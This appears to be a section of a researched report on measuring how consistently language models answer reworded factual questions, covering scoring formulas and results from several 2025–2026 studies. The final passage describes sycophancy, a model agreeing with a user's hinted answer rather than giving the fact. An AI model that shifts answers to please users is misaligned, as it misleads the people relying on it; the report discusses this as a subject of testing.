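Mean accuracy is the average of *p*, or 55%, and doesn't measure stability.

The at-least-once rate is the share of questions with *c* ≥ 1, which is 75% here. The every-time rate is the share with *c* = *n*, which is 25%. For paraphrase sets, Faghih and colleagues call these A_any and A_strict. They treat A_any as an estimate of the model's knowledge, including answers it doesn't always produce, because they argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-text answer by chance. This argument is reasonable for an exact birthday, but not for a question with few plausible answers. A model that guessed at random among four candidates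 would be right at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. The at-least-once rate is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know the answer, because they can't tell which reply is correct.

The every-time rate is very sensitive to errors in the test. If a faulty paraphrase or a marking error turned one of the five answers to question A from right to wrong, the every-time rate would fall from 25% to zero, while mean accuracy would fall only from 55% to 50%. The every-time and at-least-once rates also depend on the number of wordings, since each extra wording can only lower the every-time rate and raise the at-least-once rate. Two models can therefore be compared fairly only if they answered the same number of wordings.

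### Estimating other numbers of attempts

The tester can also use the five results to estimate what would happen with only two attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test that simulates customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. It complements the older pass@k, the chance that at least one does. The formulas for each question are:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
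- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Question B's five answers form ten pairs, and six of them exclude the wrong answer, so pass^2 is 0.6. Averaged over the four questions, pass^2 is 42.5% and pass@2 is 67.5%. With *k* = 5, the formulas give the every-time rate of 25% and the at-least-once rate of 75%.

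The shortcut of using *p*ᵏ for pass^k and 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for pass@k gives 45% and 65% in the example. The first figure is too high and the second too low, and the error grows with *k*. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly has a 59% chance of getting five out of five. If it does, the shortcut puts its chance of ever failing at zero, although its true chance of 60 correct answers in a row is 0.2%.

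The exact formula for pass^k gives zero for any question with fewer than *k* correct answers. For question C and three attempts, it gives zero, while the shortcut gives 6.4%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the shortcut for this reason and discloses that the shortcut is biased. The exact formula is still better for an average over many questions, because its errors on individual questions cancel out.

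The exact formulas don't work if *k* is larger than the number of times each question was asked. For such cases, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use the results for all the questions to fit a curve describing how the chance of success varies between questions, then calculate the score from that curve. When they used ten runs per question to predict pass^k for 60 attempts, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. But the method can't make up for a very small test. With 30 questions and five runs each, the 95% confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the exact formulas whenever there are enough runs, and most people testing factual answers can ask each question at least *k* times.

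### Agreement scores

The share of sets with more than one result is the simplest measure of disagreement. In the example it is 50%, because questions B and C each have both right and wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues call it the non-determinism rate, although they turned random sampling off and measured the effect of wording. A set counts the same whether it has one stray answer or an even split, and the share tends to rise as the tester adds wordings.

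Pairwise agreement takes the size of the split into account. It is the share of all possible pairs of answers to a question that match, averaged over the questions. If the tester compares only right and wrong, the formula for each question is:

(*c*(*c* − 1) + (*n* − *c*)(*n* − *c* − 1)) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The average in the example is 0.75, but this includes a perfect score for question D, which the model never answered correctly. Published figures can include many such questions. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini was either always right or always wrong across all 12 sets of instructions on 88% of questions from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Faghih and colleagues found that the same model answered only about 16% of their own SimpleQA sample correctly, so it probably got most of that 88% wrong every time.

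Right-or-wrong labels also hide differences between wrong answers, as with the three companies named as the developer of iCloud. If no two wrong answers to the same question matched, agreement would fall to 0.1 for question C and zero for question D, and the average would be 0.425 instead of 0.75. A tester who wants to know whether users will get conflicting information should compare the answers rather than their labels.

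Campese and Lauriola measure how similar a model's answers are by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and averaging the similarity between pairs. This avoids having to decide whether two answers match, but the score may also reflect differences in phrasing. The largest Qwen3 model they tested was more accurate than the next largest but scored lower for similarity, and they suggest that it varied its phrasing more. Two answers that give contradictory dates may also get a high similarity score. For short factual answers, a direct check for a match is easier to interpret.

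### Outcome consistency and XParaCon

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to separate consistency from accuracy in agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Their outcome consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a right-or-wrong result, *p*(1 − *p*), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1.

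The average in the example is 0.60. Question B scores only 0.36, although the model answered it correctly four times out of five, so the score is not a percentage of stable answers. The score is also too high with few runs. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly on each run should score 0, but its average score over five runs is 0.2, because chance usually produces an uneven split. Doubling the right-or-wrong pairwise agreement and subtracting 1 removes this bias and gives 0.50 for the example. An earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so the 2026 conference paper is the better source for the formula.

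Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly and outcome consistency remained low.

Choi's XParaCon score is specific to rewording. For each multiple-choice question in RoParQ, the model answers three wordings, each with the options in eight different orders. This gives an accuracy for each wording, and the standard deviation of the three accuracies shows how much the wording matters. XParaCon is −log₂ of the average standard deviation over all questions. An increase of 1 in the score therefore means that the average standard deviation is half as large, so a score of 2 corresponds to 25 percentage points and a score of 3 to 12.5.

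Treating the five askings in the example as five wordings gives an average standard deviation of 0.222 and a score of 2.17. The formula does not specify which version of the standard deviation to use, and dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* gives a score of 2.01. A model whose accuracy never varied between wordings would have an infinite score, even if it was always wrong. A model that answered correctly for four of the eight option orders under every wording would also have an infinite score, although its answers depend on the order.

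RoParQ's questions were also selected for sensitivity to wording. Choi kept a question only if Llama 3.1 8B answered it correctly in all eight orders under only one or two of the three wordings. About a third of the candidates met this condition. The scores can rank models on such questions, but they don't show how often wording matters on ordinary ones.

### Comparing the original wording with the rest

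The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the majority result across the paraphrase set. It can reveal changes that cancel out in the average. Suppose the original wording in the example produced the one wrong answer to question B and one of the two correct answers to question C. The model then gets A and C right on the original wording, but A and B right by majority. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the results for B and C differ, so the mismatch rate is 50%.

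If the original wording had instead produced a correct answer to B and a wrong one to C, the mismatch rate would be zero with the same totals. The score measures how typical the original wording is, so a low rate doesn't mean the answers to the other wordings agree.

Rabanser and colleagues make the same comparison with a ratio, dividing accuracy on the reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. In the first version of the example, the model gets 50% on the originals and 56% on the other wordings, so the ratio is 1. This suggests perfect robustness, although rewording changed the majority result on half the questions.

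### Which score to use

| Purpose | Most suitable score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how much models get right | Mean accuracy across all wordings | The number of wordings |
| Judge a product that must be right for every user | Every-time rate | The number of askings and the share of faulty paraphrases |
| Look for facts that a model sometimes produces | At-least-once rate | The chance of a lucky guess |
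| Predict the results of a few attempts | pass@k and pass^k | *k* and the number of runs |
| Estimate how often two users get conflicting answers | Pairwise agreement between the answers themselves | Mean accuracy |
| Compare how consistently models succeed or fail at tasks | Outcome consistency | Mean accuracy and the number of runs |
| Check whether a test result depends on the original wording | Mismatch rate | Accuracy on the original wording |
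| Compare a model with published RoParQ results | XParaCon | Mean accuracy and the type of standard deviation |

If a paper reports how many questions had zero correct answers, how many had one, and so on, readers can calculate most of the right-or-wrong scores themselves. Campese and Lauriola report these counts for the Qwen3 models, from zero to nine correct answers per set. To calculate the mismatch rate, readers also need the result on the original wording, and to calculate agreement between wrong answers, they need the answers themselves.

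## What consistency tests have found

In the main consistency tests, a model's overall score often stays nearly the same while many individual answers change. However, most of the models tested are now old, and the largest recent test of current models involves little recall of facts.

### Rewording factual questions

The most detailed results on rewording come from a July 2026 study by Faghih and colleagues. They tested 13 models on 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (which covers popular misconceptions), 989 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 152 harder ones from MATH-500. Each GSM8K problem had about eight rewordings. The newest models, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, came out in spring 2025, so the results are for models more than a year and a half old.

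With random sampling off, most of the differences should come from the wording, though nondeterminism may account for a few. These are the results for the four OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct on original wording | Correct by majority | Mismatch rate | At-least-once rate | Every-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
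| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of a steady score hiding unsteady answers. Its accuracy on the original wordings and its accuracy by majority differ by only 0.1 points. Yet the result changed on 13.9% of the questions, and 29.7% of the paraphrase sets contained more than one result. (A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies about 39% for the second figure, so it is only approximate.)

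The score barely moved because the gains and losses were almost equal. The published percentages work out at roughly these numbers of questions:

| | Correct by majority | Not correct by majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on original wording | 353 | 45 | 398 |
| Not correct on original wording | 46 | 596 | 642 |
| Total | 399 | 641 | 1,040 |

GPT-4.1 lost 45 correct answers and gained 46, so its total rose by one. These 91 questions make up less than two thirds of the mismatches. The other 54 or so switched between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy but still matters to users, because one person gets a false answer while another gets no answer.

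Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, had exactly the same 16.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA by both measures, but a mismatch rate of 23.1%. It lost about 22 correct answers and gained about 22 others, while another 45 questions moved between a wrong answer and no answer.

On obscure questions, nearly all the instability in weak models consists of answering some wordings wrongly and declining to answer others. On SimpleQA, 47% of Qwen3 1.7B's paraphrase sets contained more than one type of result (correct, wrong or declined), but only 2.4% contained a correct answer. Rewording also made some models decline more often. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original SimpleQA questions and 63.6% of the rewordings, and its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%.

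The choice of score can change which model looks better. GPT-4o scored four points higher than GPT-4.1 mini on the original wordings, but it answered slightly fewer questions correctly every time. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest mismatch rate of the four models largely because it answered about 80% of the questions incorrectly, whichever wording it received.

Of the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original wording, 31.9% were not answered correctly on a majority of wordings. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 11.3%. Some of these losses reflect lucky original answers, since a model that can answer a question on only three of nine wordings may happen to get the original right. The losses should also be compared with the gains, which are questions the model got wrong in the original wording but right on a majority of wordings. For GPT-4.1, the gains were as large as the losses.

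GPT-4.1 was more consistent on the other three sets, with mismatch rates of 9.1% on TruthfulQA, 3.1% on GSM8K and 4.9% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, its average accuracy across all wordings was 4.3 points below its accuracy on the originals, but its accuracy by majority was only 0.4 points below. This means a few rewordings of a problem typically failed while most succeeded. Faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern, and annotators found more of them in GSM8K than in any other set.

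Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers to the mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B's results differed between two wordings of a GSM8K problem 17% of the time when they looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, and 29% of the time when they also counted two different wrong numbers as a disagreement. GPT-4.1 made fewer mistakes, so its figure rose only from 8% to 10%. They did not make this comparison for the factual questions, so the SimpleQA figures leave out any contradictions between two wrong answers.

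### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

The Qwen3 models come in several sizes and can answer either directly or after a long chain of written reasoning, so they help separate the effect of size from that of reasoning. The table gives the mismatch rates from Faghih and colleagues, with reasoning off and then on. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
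|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% |
| 1.7 | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% |
| 4 | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% |
| 8 | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% |
| 14 | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| 32 | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% |

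Larger models generally answered more consistently, but most of the improvement came by 14 billion parameters. With reasoning off, the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher mismatch rate than the 14-billion-parameter model on three of the four sets. The smallest model's low mismatch rate on SimpleQA is misleading because the model declined to answer 90% of the questions.

Faghih and colleagues report that reasoning generally made the models more consistent. This is true of the average over the four sets, and of every model size on TruthfulQA and on both sets of mathematics problems. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes, including the three largest. Of the four sets, SimpleQA depends most on remembering facts, so the average is a poor guide for anyone testing factual answers.

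This is likely because reasoning changed how often the models declined to answer. With reasoning off, the 32-billion model answered 68% of the original SimpleQA questions wrongly and declined 28%. With reasoning on, it answered 50% wrongly and declined 46%. A model that guesses and declines about equally often can easily switch between the two when the wording changes. The 1.7-billion model moved the other way, from declining most questions to answering most of them wrongly, and its mismatch rate fell. Reasoning didn't improve the largest model's accuracy, which was 4.2% without it and 3.8% with it.

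The comparison is inexact because fewer questions had usable results when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, the number fell from 388 to 275. If the missing questions were unusually hard to answer or mark, reasoning would look more helpful than it was.

### Multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can compare the chosen options directly, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind for *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They took about 53,000 questions from six well-known benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini reword each one five times, and tested 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

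Across the six wordings, models gave at least two different answers to an average of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave three different answers to between 1.6% and 4.8% of questions, and all four possible answers to fewer than 1%. Most models also scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did.

Rewording hardly changed the ranking of the models. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points can't reorder models that far apart. The result is weak evidence about whether rewording could reverse the order of two models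 with similar accuracy, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

The 15% to 30% figure probably overestimates how often wording alone changes the answer. Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings. They argue that the rewordings kept their meaning because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added wordings, in either order. This argument is weak because rewordings that changed the meaning would have the same effect. They also read each answer from the model's most probable next token, which is close to the shortcut that Hua and colleagues found unreliable.

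Consistency was a sign of accuracy only in the larger models. The correlation between the two was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller ones. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to repeat the same answer regardless of the question's wording. Their accuracy figures support this, because the six lowest-ranked models scored almost identically on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each always chose the same option number.

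Lunardi and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step, five times per question, and used the most common answer. For most models that could do this reliably, accuracy rose by less than three points, while consistency fell by about 7%. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results on reasoning, but most of these older models had no special training in long reasoning, and some made up steps.

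RoParQ, which Choi published in November 2025, is smaller and more selective. It contains 3,134 general-knowledge questions (470 in the test set) and 7,140 mathematics questions (1,071 in the test set). The models date from 2025 or earlier. The table converts some of the published XParaCon scores back into the average standard deviation, in percentage points, across the three wordings of a question. Lower figures mean steadier answers.

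| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: deviation | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 22.0 | 73.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 10.4 | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 13.9 | 94.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 9.3 | 95.9% | 2.8 |

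Choi's selection of questions exaggerates the large gap in consistency between the two smaller Llama models, because Llama 3.1 8B had already been inconsistent on every question selected. Comparing the models with 70 and 405 billion parameters is a fairer test of size, and the larger model's deviation on general knowledge was barely lower. On mathematics, the smaller Qwen3 model was more consistent than the larger one.

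Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most consistent answers on both sets. However, it also wrote one of the two rewordings of every question, and a model may interpret its own phrasing more easily. Choi's figures can't show whether this affected the result.

### Current models on easy tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including some released only weeks earlier. Google DeepMind published the test on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants.

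Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that to pass a family of four prompts, a model must give 16 correct answers, four to each prompt. The researchers collected six answers to each prompt, without web search or other tools. Kelly and colleagues based their score on pass^k, so a model probably loses only part of the credit for a family after a single mistake. If its only mistake were one of its six answers to a prompt, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four answers to that prompt would be entirely correct, and the family would count as a third of a pass.

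The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% under the stricter rule. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% under the stricter rule. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, Astra's score could be off by about four points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

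If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, Astra would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). For single-try scores of 96% to 98%, the same calculation gives 52% to 72%. The actual scores were much higher because the mistakes clustered in a few families. Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264. If those mistakes had been independent, it would have failed about 41 of the 136 families, but it failed the equivalent of about ten.

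When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for solving a family at least once, the top five models all scored 100%. The models therefore have particular weak spots where they succeed on some attempts and fail on others. In testing, a question that has produced one wrong answer is worth repeating more times, because it is much more likely than the others to produce another.

Clustering gives less protection when a model has to answer many unrelated questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can compound until a model fails most tasks with many steps. If a model were 96% accurate at each step and its mistakes were independent, it would complete 17 steps without an error only about half the time.

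These scores can't replace a test of factual answers, because the prompts mostly involve looking, counting, calculating and following instructions rather than recalling facts. The variants are also not strict paraphrases. According to Faisal, they may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so a model that fails one variant may have failed because the picture was harder.

Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all errors, and miscounting objects for 23%. Of the 544 prompts, 316 contain an image, so a text-only prompt produced, on average, at most about half as many errors as a prompt with an image. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with visual tasks than with text. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor measure of its reliability on written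 questions.

The choice of prompts makes models look less reliable than they would on ordinary easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' scores, so a model's score under 100% on the stricter rule doesn't mean that people would do better.

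### Changes between model generations

The best evidence on whether newer models are steadier comes from the study of gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues published in November 2026. It measures choices that have no correct answer. In the basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 units of play money and a guaranteed amount, which varies from 5 to 15 units. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and used the answers to estimate the guaranteed amount at which the model has no preference between the two options. For a steady model, this estimate should be nearly the same each time.

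Researchers tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with the built-in reasoning mode off. The models' estimates generally varied less with each generation, both across identical runs and when the task's format changed. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones from the same generation. The researchers could not explain some exceptions among the smaller models.

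For this comparison between generations, Mikaelson and colleagues changed the answer format, the order and presentation of the options, and whether the model had to explain itself, but they did not reword the question. They used 37 rewordings only with four more recent models. One rewording described a "50% chance" as "5 in 10 times". After they set aside the most variable fifth of the rewordings, the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not vary, those for Gemini 3.8 Flash varied by 0.004 units, and those for Claude Opus 5 varied by 0.86 units. Lower figures mean steadier choices, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others.

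Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate the average payoff of a gamble and choose the larger amount. The calculation gives the same result however the problem is worded. In support, they found that older models came closer to the calculated answer when given all the options together or when they explained their reasoning, which both make the calculation easier. Full-size models also moved towards the average payoff of 10 units, from an estimate of 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

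If this explanation is right, the improvement may not carry over to factual questions. A model can calculate the value of a gamble from the numbers in the prompt, but not where Anne Redpath died. The results of Faghih and colleagues fit this distinction, since reasoning made the Qwen3 models steadier on mathematics but made most of them less steady on SimpleQA. Rabanser and colleagues also found low consistency in recent agents, which is another reason not to assume that newer models are steadier at everything.

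None of these five tests measures how often the newest models change a factual answer when someone rewords the question. Faghih and colleagues tested factual recall, but in models from 2025 and earlier, while *Humanity's First Exam* tested GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals on other kinds of task. Anyone choosing between current products should therefore test rewordings of their own questions rather than rely on the published rates.

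## Why the wording changes the answer

Rewording a question shifts the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, so its answer is most likely to change when the top answer was only slightly more probable than the next.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions produce different activity inside a model, and that models also learn to associate particular phrases with particular answers. They consider both mechanisms likely but did not test them.

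### Rare facts and unfamiliar phrasing

Kalai and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, also give a mathematical argument about facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern and so can be learned only from text that mentions them. They show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model trained purely to imitate that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and the same holds for any other share. Their argument covers errors rather than changes of answer, but if a fact appeared in only one sentence, whether the model recalls it may well depend on how closely the question resembles that sentence.

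The strongest models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which covers 13 models, reports that leading ones such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the test. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Recall was harder for less popular facts and also depended on the direction of the question. "Who founded this company?" and "Which company did this person found?" rely on the same fact, but the training text may state it mostly in one order.

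Awkward phrasing can also affect how consistently a model answers. Hagström and colleagues suspected that language models learn fluent form sooner than facts, and so might prefer a fluent answer to a correct one. Some of the ParaRel sentence patterns produce unnatural English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" or "Solar Mass is named after Sun". For the types of fact affected, the researchers compared pairs of wordings that had this problem with pairs that did not. Unnatural wording affected consistency by a similar amount in all three models they compared. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to clumsy English.

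Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026, covers up to 33 models and 13 languages. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the models averaged 88.6% in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in every language, at least 10% of the results must have changed between English and Swahili. The true share is probably higher, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. The scores are consistent with models doing worse in languages with less training text, though poor translations would also lower them.

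### Memorised test questions

The questions and answers for many public tests are online, so a model may have seen them during training. It could then answer a question from memory in its original wording but fail when the question is reworded. This would help explain why most of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested scored lower on reworded questions.

Faghih and colleagues rightly argue that memorisation can't be the only cause, because models also gained correct answers when the wording changed. But gains on some questions don't show that a model hadn't memorised others. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across the rewordings than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, five of the 13 were more accurate on the rewordings. Memorisation could explain why every model did worse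 on GSM8K, but so could faulty rewordings, which were most common in that set.

A tester can separate the two explanations by writing new questions about old facts after the model's release. The model can't have memorised the wording of these questions, so if accuracy still falls when they are reworded, memorised wording isn't the cause. For the same reason, a tester's own questions are a better basis for judging a product than a famous test.

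### Several questions in one request

People often ask for several facts at once. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* introduces a test called SLAQ, which measures how this affects each answer. The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half from the most viewed and half from the least viewed. For each article, a model wrote five short questions and one long request for the same five facts. The researchers checked these by hand, then put them to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, with random sampling turned off.

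For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts had the same result in the short answer and the long reply, either correct in both or wrong in both. Two different wrong dates count as the same result, so this figure does not measure how often the answers agreed. For the other quarter or so of the facts, the model was right in one format and wrong in the other. Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions, and most of the changes were from a correct short answer to a wrong one in the long reply. Every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both.

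This level of agreement hardly varied with model size, so the researchers call it an intrinsic property of modern language models. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because none of the models tested had more than 12 billion parameters and a weak model can score well by being wrong every time.

Accuracy in the long replies fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that several demands at once put a cumulative load on the model. But the model that wrote the questions may have started with the most obvious fact in each article and ended with the most obscure. Comparing accuracy on the first and fifth questions when each is asked alone would test this.

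They also found that right and wrong answers came in streaks. The chance of a correct answer rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They take this as a sign that, within a reply, a correct answer makes further correct answers more likely and an error makes further errors more likely. The mixture of famous and obscure topics could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on famous topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly famous, so the next answer has a 60% chance of being right, compared with 33% after a wrong answer. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, so the chance is 24%, compared with 50% after a correct answer.

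In four of the smaller models, the researchers switched off internal components one at a time to see which mattered for each answer. They divided the number of components that mattered in both formats by the number that mattered in either. This overlap averaged 31.6% for facts that the model got right both ways and 27.2% for facts that it got right only once. The lower overlap shows that processing differs somewhat more between the formats when the answers are inconsistent, but not that this difference causes the inconsistency. Some difference is expected because a right answer and a wrong one contain different words.

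A model's score on single questions may not reflect its accuracy in a product whose users ask for a biography or a comparison table. SLAQ supports testing both formats, whatever causes the gap between them.

### When the model searches first

Many chatbots search the web or a collection of documents and then answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Search can make the answers more stable, because different wordings may lead to the same page. But it also gives the wording more ways to change the answer, since the wording can affect whether the model searches, what it searches for, which documents come back and how the model reads them.

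Hagström and colleagues found that the benefit outweighed the risk in an early system called Atlas, which read 20 Wikipedia passages before completing each ParaRel sentence.

| Model | Parameters | Pairs of wordings with the same answer | Accuracy on one standard wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 67% | 67% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 71% | 75% |
| Atlas-base, without search | 330 million | 60% | 41% |
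| Atlas-base, with search | 330 million | 74% | 80% |
| Atlas-large, with search | 880 million | 77% | 81% |

Search improved the consistency of Atlas-base by 14 points, while LLaMA gained four points from a ninefold increase in size. Testing Atlas without search is a little unfair, since its developers had not trained it to work that way. But T5-base, the model they built Atlas from, scored almost the same as Atlas without search, at 59%, so the 14-point gain is probably about right. The test suited Atlas, though, because both the questions and the passages came from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata.

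Even with search, a quarter of the pairs of answers disagreed. Hagström and colleagues found that Atlas usually retrieved similar passages for different wordings, and that its answers agreed more when the passages did. They then altered the passages and confirmed that the consistency and relevance of the passages both affected the answers.

Atlas searched every time. Many newer systems use adaptive retrieval, searching only when the model seems to need it, which saves money and avoids distracting documents. *How You Ask Matters!* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, April 2026) tested this approach on six sets of questions, with six machine-made variations of each question, including a casual version, a command and one with spelling mistakes. Twelve people also rewrote 600 of the questions, twice each.

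Human rewrites of a question also changed whether a model with 32 billion parameters decided to search, in up to 55% of cases depending on the set. This figure seems to count a question if either of its two rewrites changed the decision, so the rate for a single rewrite would be lower. When a model skips a search it needed, it answers from memory, and that answer is sensitive to wording.

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the search. In one, the software searches when signals such as the token probabilities suggest that the model is uncertain. In the other, the model writes its own search requests as it reasons. The results below show the share of replies that contained the listed answer, for questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?"

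| Model | What triggers a search | Original | Human rewrites | Spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Signs of uncertainty | 37.6% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own requests | 20.2% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Signs of uncertainty | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| QwQ-32B | The model's own requests | 59.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |

These systems used a search tool that compares meanings. With a tool that matches keywords, the best combination fell from 63.4% on the original questions to 50.6% on the misspelled ones. The misspelled questions are hard to read ("Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme"), so they overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors. The human rewrites are more worrying because they lowered scores more than the misspellings did in three of the four combinations above. But people rewrote only 100 questions from each set, so the scores for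 the rewrites could be off by several points, and some rewrites may have changed the meaning.

The larger model was more accurate when it wrote its own requests, but no more consistent. On questions that combine several facts, the number of searches it made differed from the number for the original wording by an average of 78% to 88%, depending on the type of variation. Small differences in early searches can change the later ones. Both models are from 2025 or earlier, and commercial products may control their searches differently. A tester can check a product's behavior by recording whether each reply involved a search and which sources it cites.

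### Hints, personas and pushback

Some rewordings hint at the answer the user expects. If a user asks, "Anne Redpath died in London, didn't she?", a model that answers "yes" may be agreeing with the user rather than recalling a fact. This tendency to agree, called sycophancy, needs a separate test, because a model could answer consistently under neutral rewordings, which contain no such hint, and still change its answer when the question contains one.

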